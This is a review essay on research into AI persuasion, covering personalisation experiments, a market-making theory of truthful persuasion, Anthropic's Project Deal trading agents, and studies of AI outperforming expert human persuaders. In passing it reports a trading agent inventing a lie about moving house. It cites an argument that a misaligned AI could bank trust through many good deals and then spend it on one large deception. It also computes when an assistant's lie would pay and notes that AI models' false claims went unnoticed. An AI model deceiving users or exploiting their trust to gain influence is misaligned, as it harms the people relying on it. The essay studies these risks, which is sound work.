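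A study by Hause Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, illustrates how easy it is to overestimate the effect of tailoring in a conversation. More than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025). When the researchers compared the chatbots' tactics across three experiments, personalisation accompanied the most persuasion, according to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). But in a fourth experiment they included people whose chatbot didn't personalise its answers, and *Personalized to Persuade* counts the result as evidence that personalisation was ineffective.

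The two findings are compatible. Someone who is open to changing their mind may tell the chatbot more about themselves, which gives it more to respond to. Personalised replies and persuasion would then be correlated even if personalisation had no effect. Only the fourth experiment could be used to distinguish this explanation from a real effect of personalisation, because the researchers controlled whether the chatbot personalised its replies.

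### Debates in which a profile helped

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, did find that a tailored AI had an advantage over an untailored one. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a debate of about ten minutes.

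Salvi and colleagues used debates between two people without profiles as the baseline and compared the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a profile | +81% | +26% to +161% |
| GPT-4 without a profile | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| Human with a profile | −16% | −42% to +23% |

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the first interval excludes zero. Humans got no detectable benefit from the profiles, so the information alone wasn't enough.

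The 81% compares a tailored AI with an untailored human. The gain from tailoring is the ratio of the first two rows, 1.81 divided by 1.22, or about 1.5, so the profile raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 50%. This gain was barely statistically significant, since a gap that large would appear about 4% of the time if the profile made no difference. That 4% implies that the true increase in odds could plausibly be anything from 2% to slightly more than 100%.

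The debate format might partly explain why Salvi and colleagues found a gain when others didn't. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences per stage. A persuader can't try every argument in so little space, so knowing which one to pick could matter more than in a 200-word message. This is a guess, and chance is about as good an explanation. On the topics where people held the strongest opinions, the tailored AI's advantage over humans was smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero.

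### Why a correct profile may not help

In the political experiments that gave GPT-4 a profile, the profile usually came from the participants' own answers, so errors about someone's age or party don't explain any failure of tailoring. Tailoring also requires predicting which message works best on people with a given profile, and GPT-4 may not have been able to do that.

The AI may not have written very different messages. Argyle and colleagues had an AI summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence, then compared the summaries. Tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. The researchers wanted this because it let them test customisation separately from the quality of the arguments. Salvi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's style was very similar with and without a profile, on measures such as emotional tone and analytical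 language. If two messages are nearly the same, the gain from choosing between them can't be large.

GPT-4 also had instructions not to reveal the information it had. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an older definition of tailoring that includes matching the content to the person, giving them feedback about themselves, and signalling that the message is meant for them. Hackenburg and Margetts tested only the matching of content, as did Argyle and colleagues. Openly saying "since you mentioned your bad back" might work better because it gets the visitor's attention, or worse because she finds it intrusive.

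When an AI does change its arguments, it may make them worse. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what the groups believed, or correctly identified the typical view in each group but treated every member as typical. A message full of things that Democrats in their sixties supposedly care about might then annoy many of them. This would fit the results for China and NATO, where GPT-4 did better when it had no information about its readers. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several personality traits at once, it wrote one sentence for each trait instead of a message for the whole person, so they settled on a single trait.

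*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) proposes looking for stereotypes in targeted messages by telling a model the reader's age or gender and comparing the content, style and persuasive framing of what it writes. Some tests isolate the stereotypes the model supplies by itself, while others add context that may bring out more. The paper also raises the possibility that models write more persuasively for some groups than others. If so, tailoring could help with some people and backfire with others, and an average could hide both effects.

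In a letter about Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, Teeny and Matz argued that the results were weak partly because GPT-4 hadn't personalised its messages enough and because simple demographic facts were a poor substitute for psychological traits. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, accepted the first point, since their participants had seen only slight signs of tailoring. They called the second "puzzling", because decades of research show that party, race, age and gender strongly influence political opinions, and because campaigns can actually get this information.

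Someone's party may mainly predict their starting opinion of NATO, whereas tailoring requires information about which argument will move them. If Democrats and Republicans start far apart but both respond best to the same argument, knowing someone's party helps a persuader predict their opinion but not choose what to say. Psychological traits could be more useful for choosing words, as the ads for Rome suggest. However, Matz and Teeny's participants had filled in a 30-item personality questionnaire, and an AI that had to infer those traits from someone's chats would make more mistakes.

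A persuader could also measure which messages work instead of guessing. Argyle and colleagues describe research by Ben Tappin and colleagues, who tested political messages in advance and used machine learning to select the ones that worked best on particular groups. This is close to what the formula describes. According to Hackenburg and Margetts, this approach had a significant advantage over untailored strategies, but only on some issues. So even with good measurements, tailoring seems to help only on issues where different people respond to different arguments.

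### Outcomes and sample sizes

Tailoring a message seems to improve people's ratings of it more reliably than it raises the amount they would pay. In one of the 2024 experiments by Matz and colleagues, 320 people each read one iPhone ad and one political speech. They rated messages that suited them as more effective, but the researchers couldn't detect any increase in how much they would spend on the phone or give to the politician. Tailored ads for the weekend in Rome did raise the amount people said they would pay, although no one had to book the trip. Other features of a message can have similarly uneven effects. Wei and colleagues point to experiments on charity appeals in which a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy without consistently changing donations. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money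 than generic ones in only one of its two studies.

A gain as small as the 0.5 pp in the example is also very hard to detect. Argyle and colleagues had a little over 300 people for each type of message in each experiment, which they considered enough to detect differences of about 2 points. Detecting a difference a quarter of that size requires sixteen times as many people, or about 5,000 per message. Their results therefore count against a large gain but not a small one, as they acknowledge. The same is true of Hackenburg and Margetts's results, since a rough calculation from their published figures gives a plausible range from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of just under 1 point.

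Small experiments also tend to overstate the gains they report, because they detect a gain only when the estimate happens to be large. Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with and without a profile using 150 debates of each kind, so the true effect is probably smaller than 49%, if it exists.

There aren't yet enough experiments on personalisation for a meta-analysis to show how much it adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation, so the meta-analysis can't show whether a profile makes an AI more persuasive.

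The results of the seven studies also varied more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to account for this with the model, the subject and whether there was a conversation. Together, these factors explained 82% of the variation between studies, and conversations did better than single messages. But the analysis estimated five separate effects from only 12 results, so it could have fitted almost any set of results, as Hölbling and colleagues warn.

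An online seller is much better placed than most researchers to find out whether tailoring works. If it has a million visitors, it can easily use 10,000 of them to compare two messages. If tailoring adds 0.5 percentage points to the share who buy, that is 5,000 more sales among the million.

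## Truthful persuasion by finding offers people want

An online seller with a million visitors can test which words sell a product best, and it can also find out that some visitors want a different product. The gym's truthful assistant did this when it offered the pool pass, and then it only had to tell the visitor the truth about the pass.

Advertisers already work partly by finding people who want what they sell. The Diff's *longreads open thread 157* contrasts this with an older view, associated with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, that big companies create the desires their products satisfy. That view made more sense when advertisers mostly promoted brands. According to The Diff, ads that ask for an immediate response work best when the targeting system finds people who already want the product.

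### Persuasion as market-making

According to the market-making argument, a persuader should look mainly for actions that benefit both the target and itself. The easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them that it is in their interest, and that is easiest when it is true, because then there is honest evidence for it. Any two people can make only so many such deals with each other, but someone who knows what many people have and want can arrange deals among them and take a share of each.

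Financial market makers earn their living by making offers people want. They buy shares from people who want to sell now and sell them later, at a slightly higher price, to people who want to buy. Both sides pay a little for the convenience of trading when they want to, although it can look as if the market makers have talked them into giving away something for nothing.

The argument's main historical example is Lyndon Johnson, who became Democratic leader in the US Senate in 1953. The post carried almost no formal power, and his two predecessors had lost their seats. In *Master of the Senate*, Robert Caro describes how Johnson made it powerful. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, so many of them sat on committees that didn't suit them. Johnson treated all 203 seats as things to trade. He persuaded senators to exchange assignments, which gave them committees they valued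 more and left them owing him favors. He also traded support on one bill for support on another, and votes for campaign money or help with local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, so charm can't explain much of his success.

### A trade that needs a broker

A small example shows what a broker adds. Three imaginary senators each hold one committee seat and can't hold two. The numbers show how much each senator values each seat:

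| Senator | Agriculture | Finance | Armed Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen | 50 (holds it) | 80 | 20 |
| Baker | 20 | 50 (holds it) | 80 |
| Cole | 80 | 20 | 50 (holds it) |

Allen wants to swap with Baker, which would take him from 50 to 80. But Baker would go from 50 to 20, so he refuses. Baker wants Cole's seat and Cole wants Allen's, but those swaps also fail because one senator would gain 30 and the other would lose 30. Adding a favour doesn't help if the giver loses as much from it as the receiver gains, because making up for the other senator's loss would use up the whole gain.

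A broker who knows what all three want can move Allen to Finance, Baker to Armed Services and Cole to Agriculture, and each of them gains 30. If he asks each for a favour that reduces that gain by 10, they are still 20 ahead, and he has obtained three favours without lying or needing special eloquence.

The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. Among 10 people, there are 45 possible two-way swaps and 240 possible three-way swaps. Among 100 people, there are 4,950 and 323,400. Most would be useless, but a computer can check all 323,400, which a person can't. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) similarly treats the computation needed to find persuasive messages, whether brains or machines do it, as a key part of the resources persuasion requires.

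Errors in the profiles are a problem here too. If the broker has an 80% chance of being right about each senator, and the errors are independent, the chance of being right about all three is only 51%. Still, a mistaken offer often does less harm than a mistaken pitch, because a senator who doesn't want the Finance seat will say so, and the broker can correct the profile and try another combination.

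### Why the argument gives a lower limit

Proponents see truthful deal-finding as a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could be. An AI that can flatter and deceive can also persuade without doing either, so its best strategy overall should work at least as well as its best truthful one. If an AI could become far more persuasive than any human just by finding better deals, it would be even more persuasive using its full abilities.

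However, this reasoning assumes that the target trusts the assistant. People who know that an assistant will lie whenever lying helps it may turn down its honest offers too. An assistant that could prove it was unable to lie might get more acceptances than one free to use any tactic. The limit also depends on how good the AI is at finding deals, which is an empirical question.

Not everyone agrees that persuasion is mostly about finding out what people want. In the comments on *slightly super persuasion will do*, an essay about AI systems gaining power through persuasion, one reader suggests simulating the target and testing arguments on the simulation. Another replies that cult leaders such as Charles Manson used drugs and power games to change what their followers valued, which has little to do with offering people what they already want. Both could be right about different cases. The market-making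 argument depends only on the power of offering people what they already want, because it concerns what an AI could do without changing their values.

Even Johnson didn't rely on good deals alone. He was famous for badgering, flattering and threatening his colleagues, and critics ask why he needed to if the deals were good. One answer is that he wanted something from every senator on every vote, and haranguing one for an hour showed which votes he really cared about. But a senator who owed his committee seat to Johnson also knew that future favours depended on keeping him happy. This made refusing him riskier, so his record makes attractive offers look more effective than they are by themselves.

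### AI agents trading real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested a simple form of deal-finding with people's own belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got a Claude agent with a $100 budget. The agents advertised items, haggled and closed deals in an online marketplace without consulting the employees. They listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

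The employees seemed content. Their average fairness rating was close to 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that a deal favoured neither party, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One employee received a snowboard identical to one he already had. The agent had matched his taste perfectly but not his needs, and a few more seconds of interview would have prevented the mistake.

Anthropic also ran three versions of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. For items that sold in at least two versions of the market, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. In one case, an employee's broken folding bike sold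 to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Of the two advantages, only extra deals can make both parties better off, as the market-making argument requires. A better price just moves money from one party to the other. The employees didn't notice when they lost out on price. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 for fairness and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

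The project doesn't show how readily people accept offers from an AI. The agents bargained with one another, and the employees never had the chance to refuse a deal. The employees also worked at an AI company, had volunteered to take part, and were spending money the company had given them. The agents matched buyers with sellers one pair at a time, so no broker arranged larger trades.

The agents weren't entirely truthful either. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent explained a delay by claiming it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model was playing a person on the internet. The lie did no harm, but nobody had asked the agent to lie, and the agents had little reason to deceive anyone in such a friendly market.

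### Does exaggeration sell better?

A common objection to the market-making argument is that exaggerating an offer's benefits is easier than finding an offer that has them. Public health officials have spent decades truthfully telling people that exercise and a better diet are good for them, with modest results, while fad diets spread through celebrities. Envy can also persuade people. Arnold Schwarzenegger has said that he pretended to want the lead in *Stop! Or My Mom Will Shoot* so that his rival Sylvester Stallone would take it. Stallone took the part, and the film flopped.

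Defenders reply that such stories are famous because they are unusual, and that people usually get one another to do things by ordinary, honest means. Some tactics that look like tricks also give people good evidence. A child who is scared of a fairground ride learns more from seeing another child enjoy it than from a parent's promise that it will be fun.

Their main reply is about credibility. Someone who deals with the same people repeatedly loses future business if they catch him lying, and people distrust strangers because a stranger has no such business to lose. Scammers get around this distrust by posing as someone the target already trusts, such as the target's bank.

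How well this works depends on how often customers discover lies. Suppose an assistant earns $5 on each honest sale and expects to make 20 more sales to the same customer, worth $100 in total. A lie would earn it an extra $30 today, but the customer will leave if she discovers it. The lie pays if the chance of discovery is below 30%. If she would also take an equally good customer with her, the assistant could lose $200, and the lie pays only if the chance is below 15%. A customer would discover within weeks that a refund from her health insurer had been invented, so a seller who wanted repeat business should avoid that lie. But she might never find out that an assistant had exaggerated how much swimming would help her back.

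For one-off sales, the reply relies on people being suspicious enough, and the subjects in the coin-jar experiment weren't.

A good reputation can also make later deception easier. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting such an AI will usually be in people's interest, so it shouldn't be pictured as a salesman working on a reluctant customer. The difficulty is noticing the rare occasion when something is wrong and caring enough to look into it. After a thousand good deals, an AI could therefore get people to accept a bad one that they would reject from a stranger. Small, frequent lies are a poor strategy for the reasons given in the credibility reply, but a single large lie might still be worth the loss of the AI's reputation.

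Truthful persuasion probably has the greatest advantage where people soon feel the results of their choices. In his Overcoming Bias post *Yours Is Not A World of Reason*, the economist Robin Hanson says people often have strong incentives to heed good arguments in their business and personal lives, but on abstract claims they mostly choose whom to listen to for other reasons, such as status and entertainment. If he is right, finding people better deals should work better for selling pool passes than for changing views on foreign policy, and experiments on political opinions would reveal little about how well this method works.

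### What counts as someone's interest

Defenders of the market-making argument answer the point about public health by using "interest" very broadly. On their view, someone who prefers chocolate today to better health in 30 years is turning down a trade they don't want, and true information can't make a bad deal attractive. Fad diets give people a sense of control and something to share with their friends. A single vote rarely changes an election, but voting can still be in someone's interest because it feels good.

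Critics can object that this is circular. If people's choices define their interests, then any offer they accept serves their interests, and the claim that offers that serve people's interests are easiest to sell is true by definition. Defenders respond that they are trying to predict behaviour, and that the preferences people act on are the ones that matter for that.

That's a reasonable answer for predicting choices. In the decision model, a persuader needs only B, F and C, the benefit, feeling and cost as the target sees them, to predict what she will choose. But whether the deal was good for her depends on V − P, what she actually got minus what she paid. Under the broad definition, the panderer's compliments are part of her interest because they raise F. Even the deceiver's refund could be part of it, if the definition includes benefits she expects, whether or not they arrive.

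The argument therefore has to use one definition of "interest" throughout. If "interest" means whatever moves people, the argument implies that people will accept the offers but gives no reason to think the AI will help them. If it means V − P, the claim that helpful offers are easiest to sell is a prediction that could be wrong. Testing it would require a measure of value other than the original choice, such as whether people renew at the same price, or whether they would still accept after learning everything the seller knew.

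### Having something to offer

A truthful persuader can't succeed if there is no good deal to find. If the gym has only the $60 plan and can't afford to charge less, an honest assistant can't sell it to someone who correctly values it at $50. The assistant has to find a different product, bring in another party with something the customer wants, or give up. The same limit applies to larger requests. An engineer who would go to prison for handing over a password needs something worth more than staying out of prison, and an AI may not have it.

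An AI could start by offering people services instead of money. Its knowledge might let it solve many people's problems directly, and each success would earn it more trust, information and resources for the next deal. But a deal also has to further the AI's own aims, and the offer that suits the target best may do nothing to further them.

Money is the most flexible thing to offer, which raises the problem of whether bribery counts as persuasion. Suppose the assistant gives the gym visitor a $15 voucher for signing up. She pays $60 for a plan worth $50, so with the voucher she ends up $5 better off. A threat can also get her to sign up. If refusing would cost her a $15 deposit, she signs up and loses $10 instead of $15, but she would have been better off never meeting the assistant. In both cases, the money at stake is much of the reason she accepts, and a human who offered the same voucher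 would presumably do about as well.

### The crowd on Manifold

An informal experiment in June 2025 shows how hard it is to separate persuasion from payment. Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions, and the person who posts a question usually decides how it resolves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had jokingly proposed testing for superpersuasion by having someone post a question that they must resolve "no" unless an AI persuades them to resolve it "yes". The writer of Manifold's weekly newsletter tried this with the site's human users to get a baseline. He promised to try very hard to resolve the question "no" and allowed any method except violence and other crimes.

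A couple of hundred people placed bets. Some threatened him with bad ratings or said they would eat large amounts of meat to spite vegans, and one threatened to cut off his toes. Others offered pictures of cats or play money, which didn't tempt him because he had plenty. One user read his Twitter posts and suggested donations to effective charities and a big game of hide-and-seek at a conference he was going to. Another promised supplies for an orphanage in Vietnam.

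The most persistent was a man called Tony, who sent messages every day, alternately aggressive and friendly. He used AI to write them and to find personal details online. Tony turned out to be pleasant when the two men met. He had made a side bet with his son about the outcome. In the final hours several users pledged large donations, and the newsletter writer resolved the question "yes". The donations came to roughly $4,000, and he guessed that about half would have gone to charity anyway.

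He said afterwards that he would initially have put the chance of a "no" at 80%. He gave much of the credit to Tony, so the money wasn't the only factor. But the donations fit the market-making argument quite well, because play money and cat pictures failed, while people who had found out what he cared about could offer him something he valued.

Critics replied that the experiment had mainly revealed the host's price. If anyone with $4,000 to spare could buy the result, they argued, it was weak evidence of how persuadable people are, and a more stubborn host would have reached the opposite conclusion. Another user ran an identical market after warning that he would be much harder to persuade. The stakes were also low, and the host admitted that the exercise would have been pointless if he had been impossible to persuade. He defended the result by asking what amount would have been high enough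 to count.

He also suggested a better measure, the amount of persuasion an AI gets per dollar spent. If an AI could achieve for $30 what took a crowd $4,000, that would be some evidence of unusual skill. The comparison would have to involve the same sort of person and the same request. It would also have to count bribes and computing costs together, since otherwise an AI could appear skilful just by having a large budget.

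### Rival persuaders

The people who had bet on "no" pushed back. When either side pushed harder, the other did too, and each could match the other's offers and threats. The newsletter writer took this to be a general feature of persuasion and called it "thermostatic", because a thermostat also counteracts whatever moves the temperature away from its setting. But this can't be true of all persuasion. When a group urges someone to have a drink, each person who joins in makes it easier for the next to do so, and there may be nobody arguing the other side.

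On a larger scale, *slightly super persuasion will do* reports the view that society, unlike software, adapts to new forms of attack, but finds it unconvincing because people such as Lenin and Napoleon took power anyway.

Competition could at least limit how much a persuader keeps for itself. In the committee example, a broker with no rivals could demand almost 30 in favours from each senator. A second broker who knew the same things could propose the same exchange for 20, and the first would have to ask for less. People might also have an AI of their own to compare offers and bargain for them.

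Both protections weaken if the AIs aren't equally good. A broker with half as many customers as another can find only about a quarter as many possible two-way swaps and an eighth as many three-way ones, so the largest broker can make offers its rivals can't match, attract more customers and move further ahead. Employees in *Project Deal* who had weaker agents got worse prices without noticing, which suggests people may not know when to replace the AI that bargains for them.

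Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, quotes researchers who found that AI could out-persuade human experts, including at winning charity donations. The researchers are similarly uncertain about how this would affect society at large. Persuasive AI could concentrate influence among people who are already powerful, or, if it became cheap and widely available, it could help public defenders, small charities and grassroots campaigners compete with richer opponents.

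Competition doesn't necessarily favour the truth, either. Persuaders often compete to explain facts the target already knows, and the explanation that fits those facts best has an advantage. When the facts are mostly random, a false explanation can fit them better than the true one. For example, someone who has slept well for three nights may find "it was the supplement" more convincing than "it was luck", even if luck is correct.

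### Good deals that leave everyone worse off

An honest deal can benefit the person who accepts it and still harm other people. Suppose an AI offers 1,000 people $8 each for access to their address books. It learns a little more about everyone from each address book. This lets it drive harder bargains, so each address book costs every one of the 1,000 people 2 cents.

| People who accept | Result for each person who accepts | Result for each person who refuses |
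|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$7.98 | −$0.02 |
| 400 | $0 | −$8 |
| 999 | −$11.98 | −$19.98 |
| 1,000 | −$12 | (nobody refuses) |

Accepting leaves a person $7.98 better off than refusing, whatever the others do, so everyone accepts. Each person gains $8 but loses 1,000 × $0.02 = $20, and so ends up $12 worse off than if nobody had accepted.

The AI could disclose all of this, including the table, and each person would still do better by accepting. A rule against the deal, or an agreement among the 1,000 to refuse it, would protect them, but better information wouldn't.

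The same thing could happen with power instead of money. Each person may prefer that an AI not become too influential and still accept its help, because one refusal would barely slow it down. Rival AIs might raise the $8 offer, but the group would come out ahead only if the offer exceeded $20. If the harm came from one AI holding all the address books, splitting them among several rivals could also reduce the 2-cent harm.

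## Factual appeals that win donations and other actions

The market-making argument relies on a persuader who can find a better offer. Experimenters rarely allow that. They choose the request in advance, such as a donation, a signature or a change of mind, and have the AI argue for it. In several large recent experiments the AI argued mainly with facts, so the results give some idea of how persuasive information is when the persuader can't improve the offer.

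### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026; later retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) compared AI models with people who had a talent for persuasion or a career in it. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

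The researchers recruited three groups of experts as strong human opponents. For the first, they ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete. The second group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten positions themselves, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The third group came from a British fundraising firm, where the typical canvasser had held about 10,000 fundraising conversations. The best-performing experts could win up to £1,000.

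| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Best of the tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

The debaters beat ordinary online workers by 3.6 points, and the AI beat the debaters by 4.6. No individual did better than the AI's average. The highest estimate for any one person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

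The AI's lead also held on all ten issues and in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined, although everyone in those subgroups had volunteered for paid online studies. The lead was much larger among people who initially disagreed with the position (8.7 points) than among those who already leaned towards it (3.7 points). Some of that difference is probably due to the limits of the scale, because someone who starts at 90 out of 100 can't move up by more than 10.

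The contest favored the AI in some ways. Participants couldn't see or hear the human persuaders, who had to write every message during the conversation rather than paste in prepared text. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that a friend or doctor can draw on an existing relationship, unlike a stranger.

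### Speed, length and the number of claims

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching. They spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and read its instructions. It also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more claims that someone could check. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1 point, which could be chance, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1. (The comparable gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The figure of 4.6 compares the debaters with the AI's average over all three experiments.)

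Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked much better. In the first experiment, a debater's average reply was 54 words long and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

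The researchers think that the AI is normally more persuasive than humans because it makes more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the restrictions. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans.

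This is good evidence that the number of claims matters, but nobody varied that number by itself. The restrictions also changed the length of the messages and the waiting time, and a reader who waits a minute and a half for 50 words has more time to think of objections. The coached debaters' results also fit the theory poorly. Their 54% increase was only 1.6 extra claims, so they must have gone from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The restricted AI made well over twice as many and did no better. Either the debaters chose their claims well or something else they did worked.

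Whether the claims were true made little difference. The number of accurate claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, less than the total number of claims did. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think the partner had lied or made things up (the correlation was 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones. The AI models ranged from more accurate than the humans to far less accurate.

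A factual appeal in these experiments therefore isn't always truthful in the sense used so far. An AI told to inform people will raise B, the benefit they expect, but may raise it above the true level, and they probably won't notice.

It is also unclear why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A long list is also more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader. If that is the reason, a good profile could partly replace the other 36 claims. The experiment couldn't test this because every AI had the same basic instructions to lead with information.

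### A pound for Save the Children

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for money, because moving a slider costs nothing. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of these canvassers or with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

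Compared with the control group, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. The confidence interval for the 14.7-point difference runs from 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI's lead is well established, at least in this setting. (Clark gives a lead of 10.8 points, a figure from an earlier version of the paper.) The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9p more on average.

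Claude used the same strategy with everyone, which was to share concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, as instructed. It could respond to what participants said, but it had no psychological profiles of them and no other charity to suggest. The result is evidence for a good standard pitch delivered in conversation, but it provides very little evidence about tailoring the wording or the offer.

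This is also weaker evidence for factual appeals than it seems, because Claude never tried another approach. Participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasive mechanisms the researchers asked about, though its instructions concerned only one of them. The largest gap was for helping people plan when and how to act. The researchers acknowledge that people who have just been convinced may rate their conversation partner highly on everything.

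### Changing minds and getting signatures

In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue raised the signing rate the least, by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small statements of agreement up to an explicit pledge raised it by 20.6. An AI that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

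Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions. In the first experiment, instructing the AI to use them moved support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random mix of other instructions. The effects on signing were about the same, at 12 and 13 points. Versions of the AI that left people feeling they had learned more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation with signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

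In the decision model, facts about child poverty raise B, the expected benefit, but may still leave an unsympathetic person far from signing. Someone who already agrees may need only a lower cost, C, which a plan can provide by making signing feel like less trouble. The ladder of commitments probably works through F, the feeling attached to accepting, because it makes refusing embarrassing for people who have just said how much they care. It can win a signature without any false statements, but it gives the target no new reason to want what the petition asks for.

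The donation result doesn't necessarily contradict this. Claude's facts were about what a gift would do, which bears directly on the benefit of accepting. Facts about how bad a problem is don't show that 50p will help. This explanation is plausible but rather convenient, and the donation experiment couldn't test it because no group heard only about the problem. The differences between strategies in the petition experiment were also modest, since all of them worked and the best and worst were only 7.5 points apart.

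The experiments found no detectable correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but they could have missed a fairly strong one. The first tested only 15 versions of the AI and the second only eight strategies, so a rough calculation gives plausible ranges for the correlation of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they won, so there was little variation for opinion change to predict. The finding that facts did poorly at winning signatures, after doing so well on opinions, is more convincing, especially as the researchers had committed to that comparison before running the second experiment.

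Most experiments on tailored wording measured opinions. If persuasion methods can rank differently when the outcome is an action, these experiments are less informative than they seem. Tailoring might have a larger or smaller effect on how many people accept an offer than on their opinions.

The petition experiments also measured other actions. In the first experiment, people who had talked with the persuasive AI gave the sponsoring organisation an extra 4.9 percentage points of their bonus, or 8p. They were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money they had raised with that organisation instead of moving it to another charity. In a duller task, where each click on a screen earned the organisation 3p, they made only 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100, and that result depended on the petition about child poverty. Donations rose much less than in the Save the Children experiment, where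 the AI asked for money directly. One reason may be that the AI's main instruction in the petition experiment was to get a signature.

### Appeals written for the donor

In *Increasing effective charitable giving with personalized LLM conversations*, White, Allen and colleagues (2025) asked 1,952 people to divide $1 between their favourite charity and the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rate among the world's most effective. Some participants had a personalised conversation with an AI that argued for the malaria charity, some read a fixed AI-written message, and a control group had an unrelated conversation. The personalised conversation raised donations to the malaria charity by 46.6%, and the fixed message raised them by 28.7%.

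These are relative increases. A 46.6% increase would be an extra 9 cents if the control group gave the malaria charity 20 cents, and an extra 19 cents if it gave 40 cents.

The conversation's advantage could come from personalisation, but a conversation can also be longer than a fixed message, answer objections, and hold people's attention. To isolate personalisation, the researchers would have needed a second chatbot that talked just as much without adapting to the person. *Increasing the effectiveness of charitable giving with AI-generated persuasion*, a later account of the experiment, reports 1,949 participants and nearly identical results. It drops the emphasis on personalisation and presents the findings as a test of whether sufficiently compelling evidence can change how people give.

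On that reading, the study is one of the better examples of a truthful appeal. The AI had a strong case to make, and many people presumably hadn't heard it. But accepting cost the participants none of their own money, because the dollar was going to charity either way. They gave up a benefit to a cause they had already chosen, which may be harder or easier than giving up cash.

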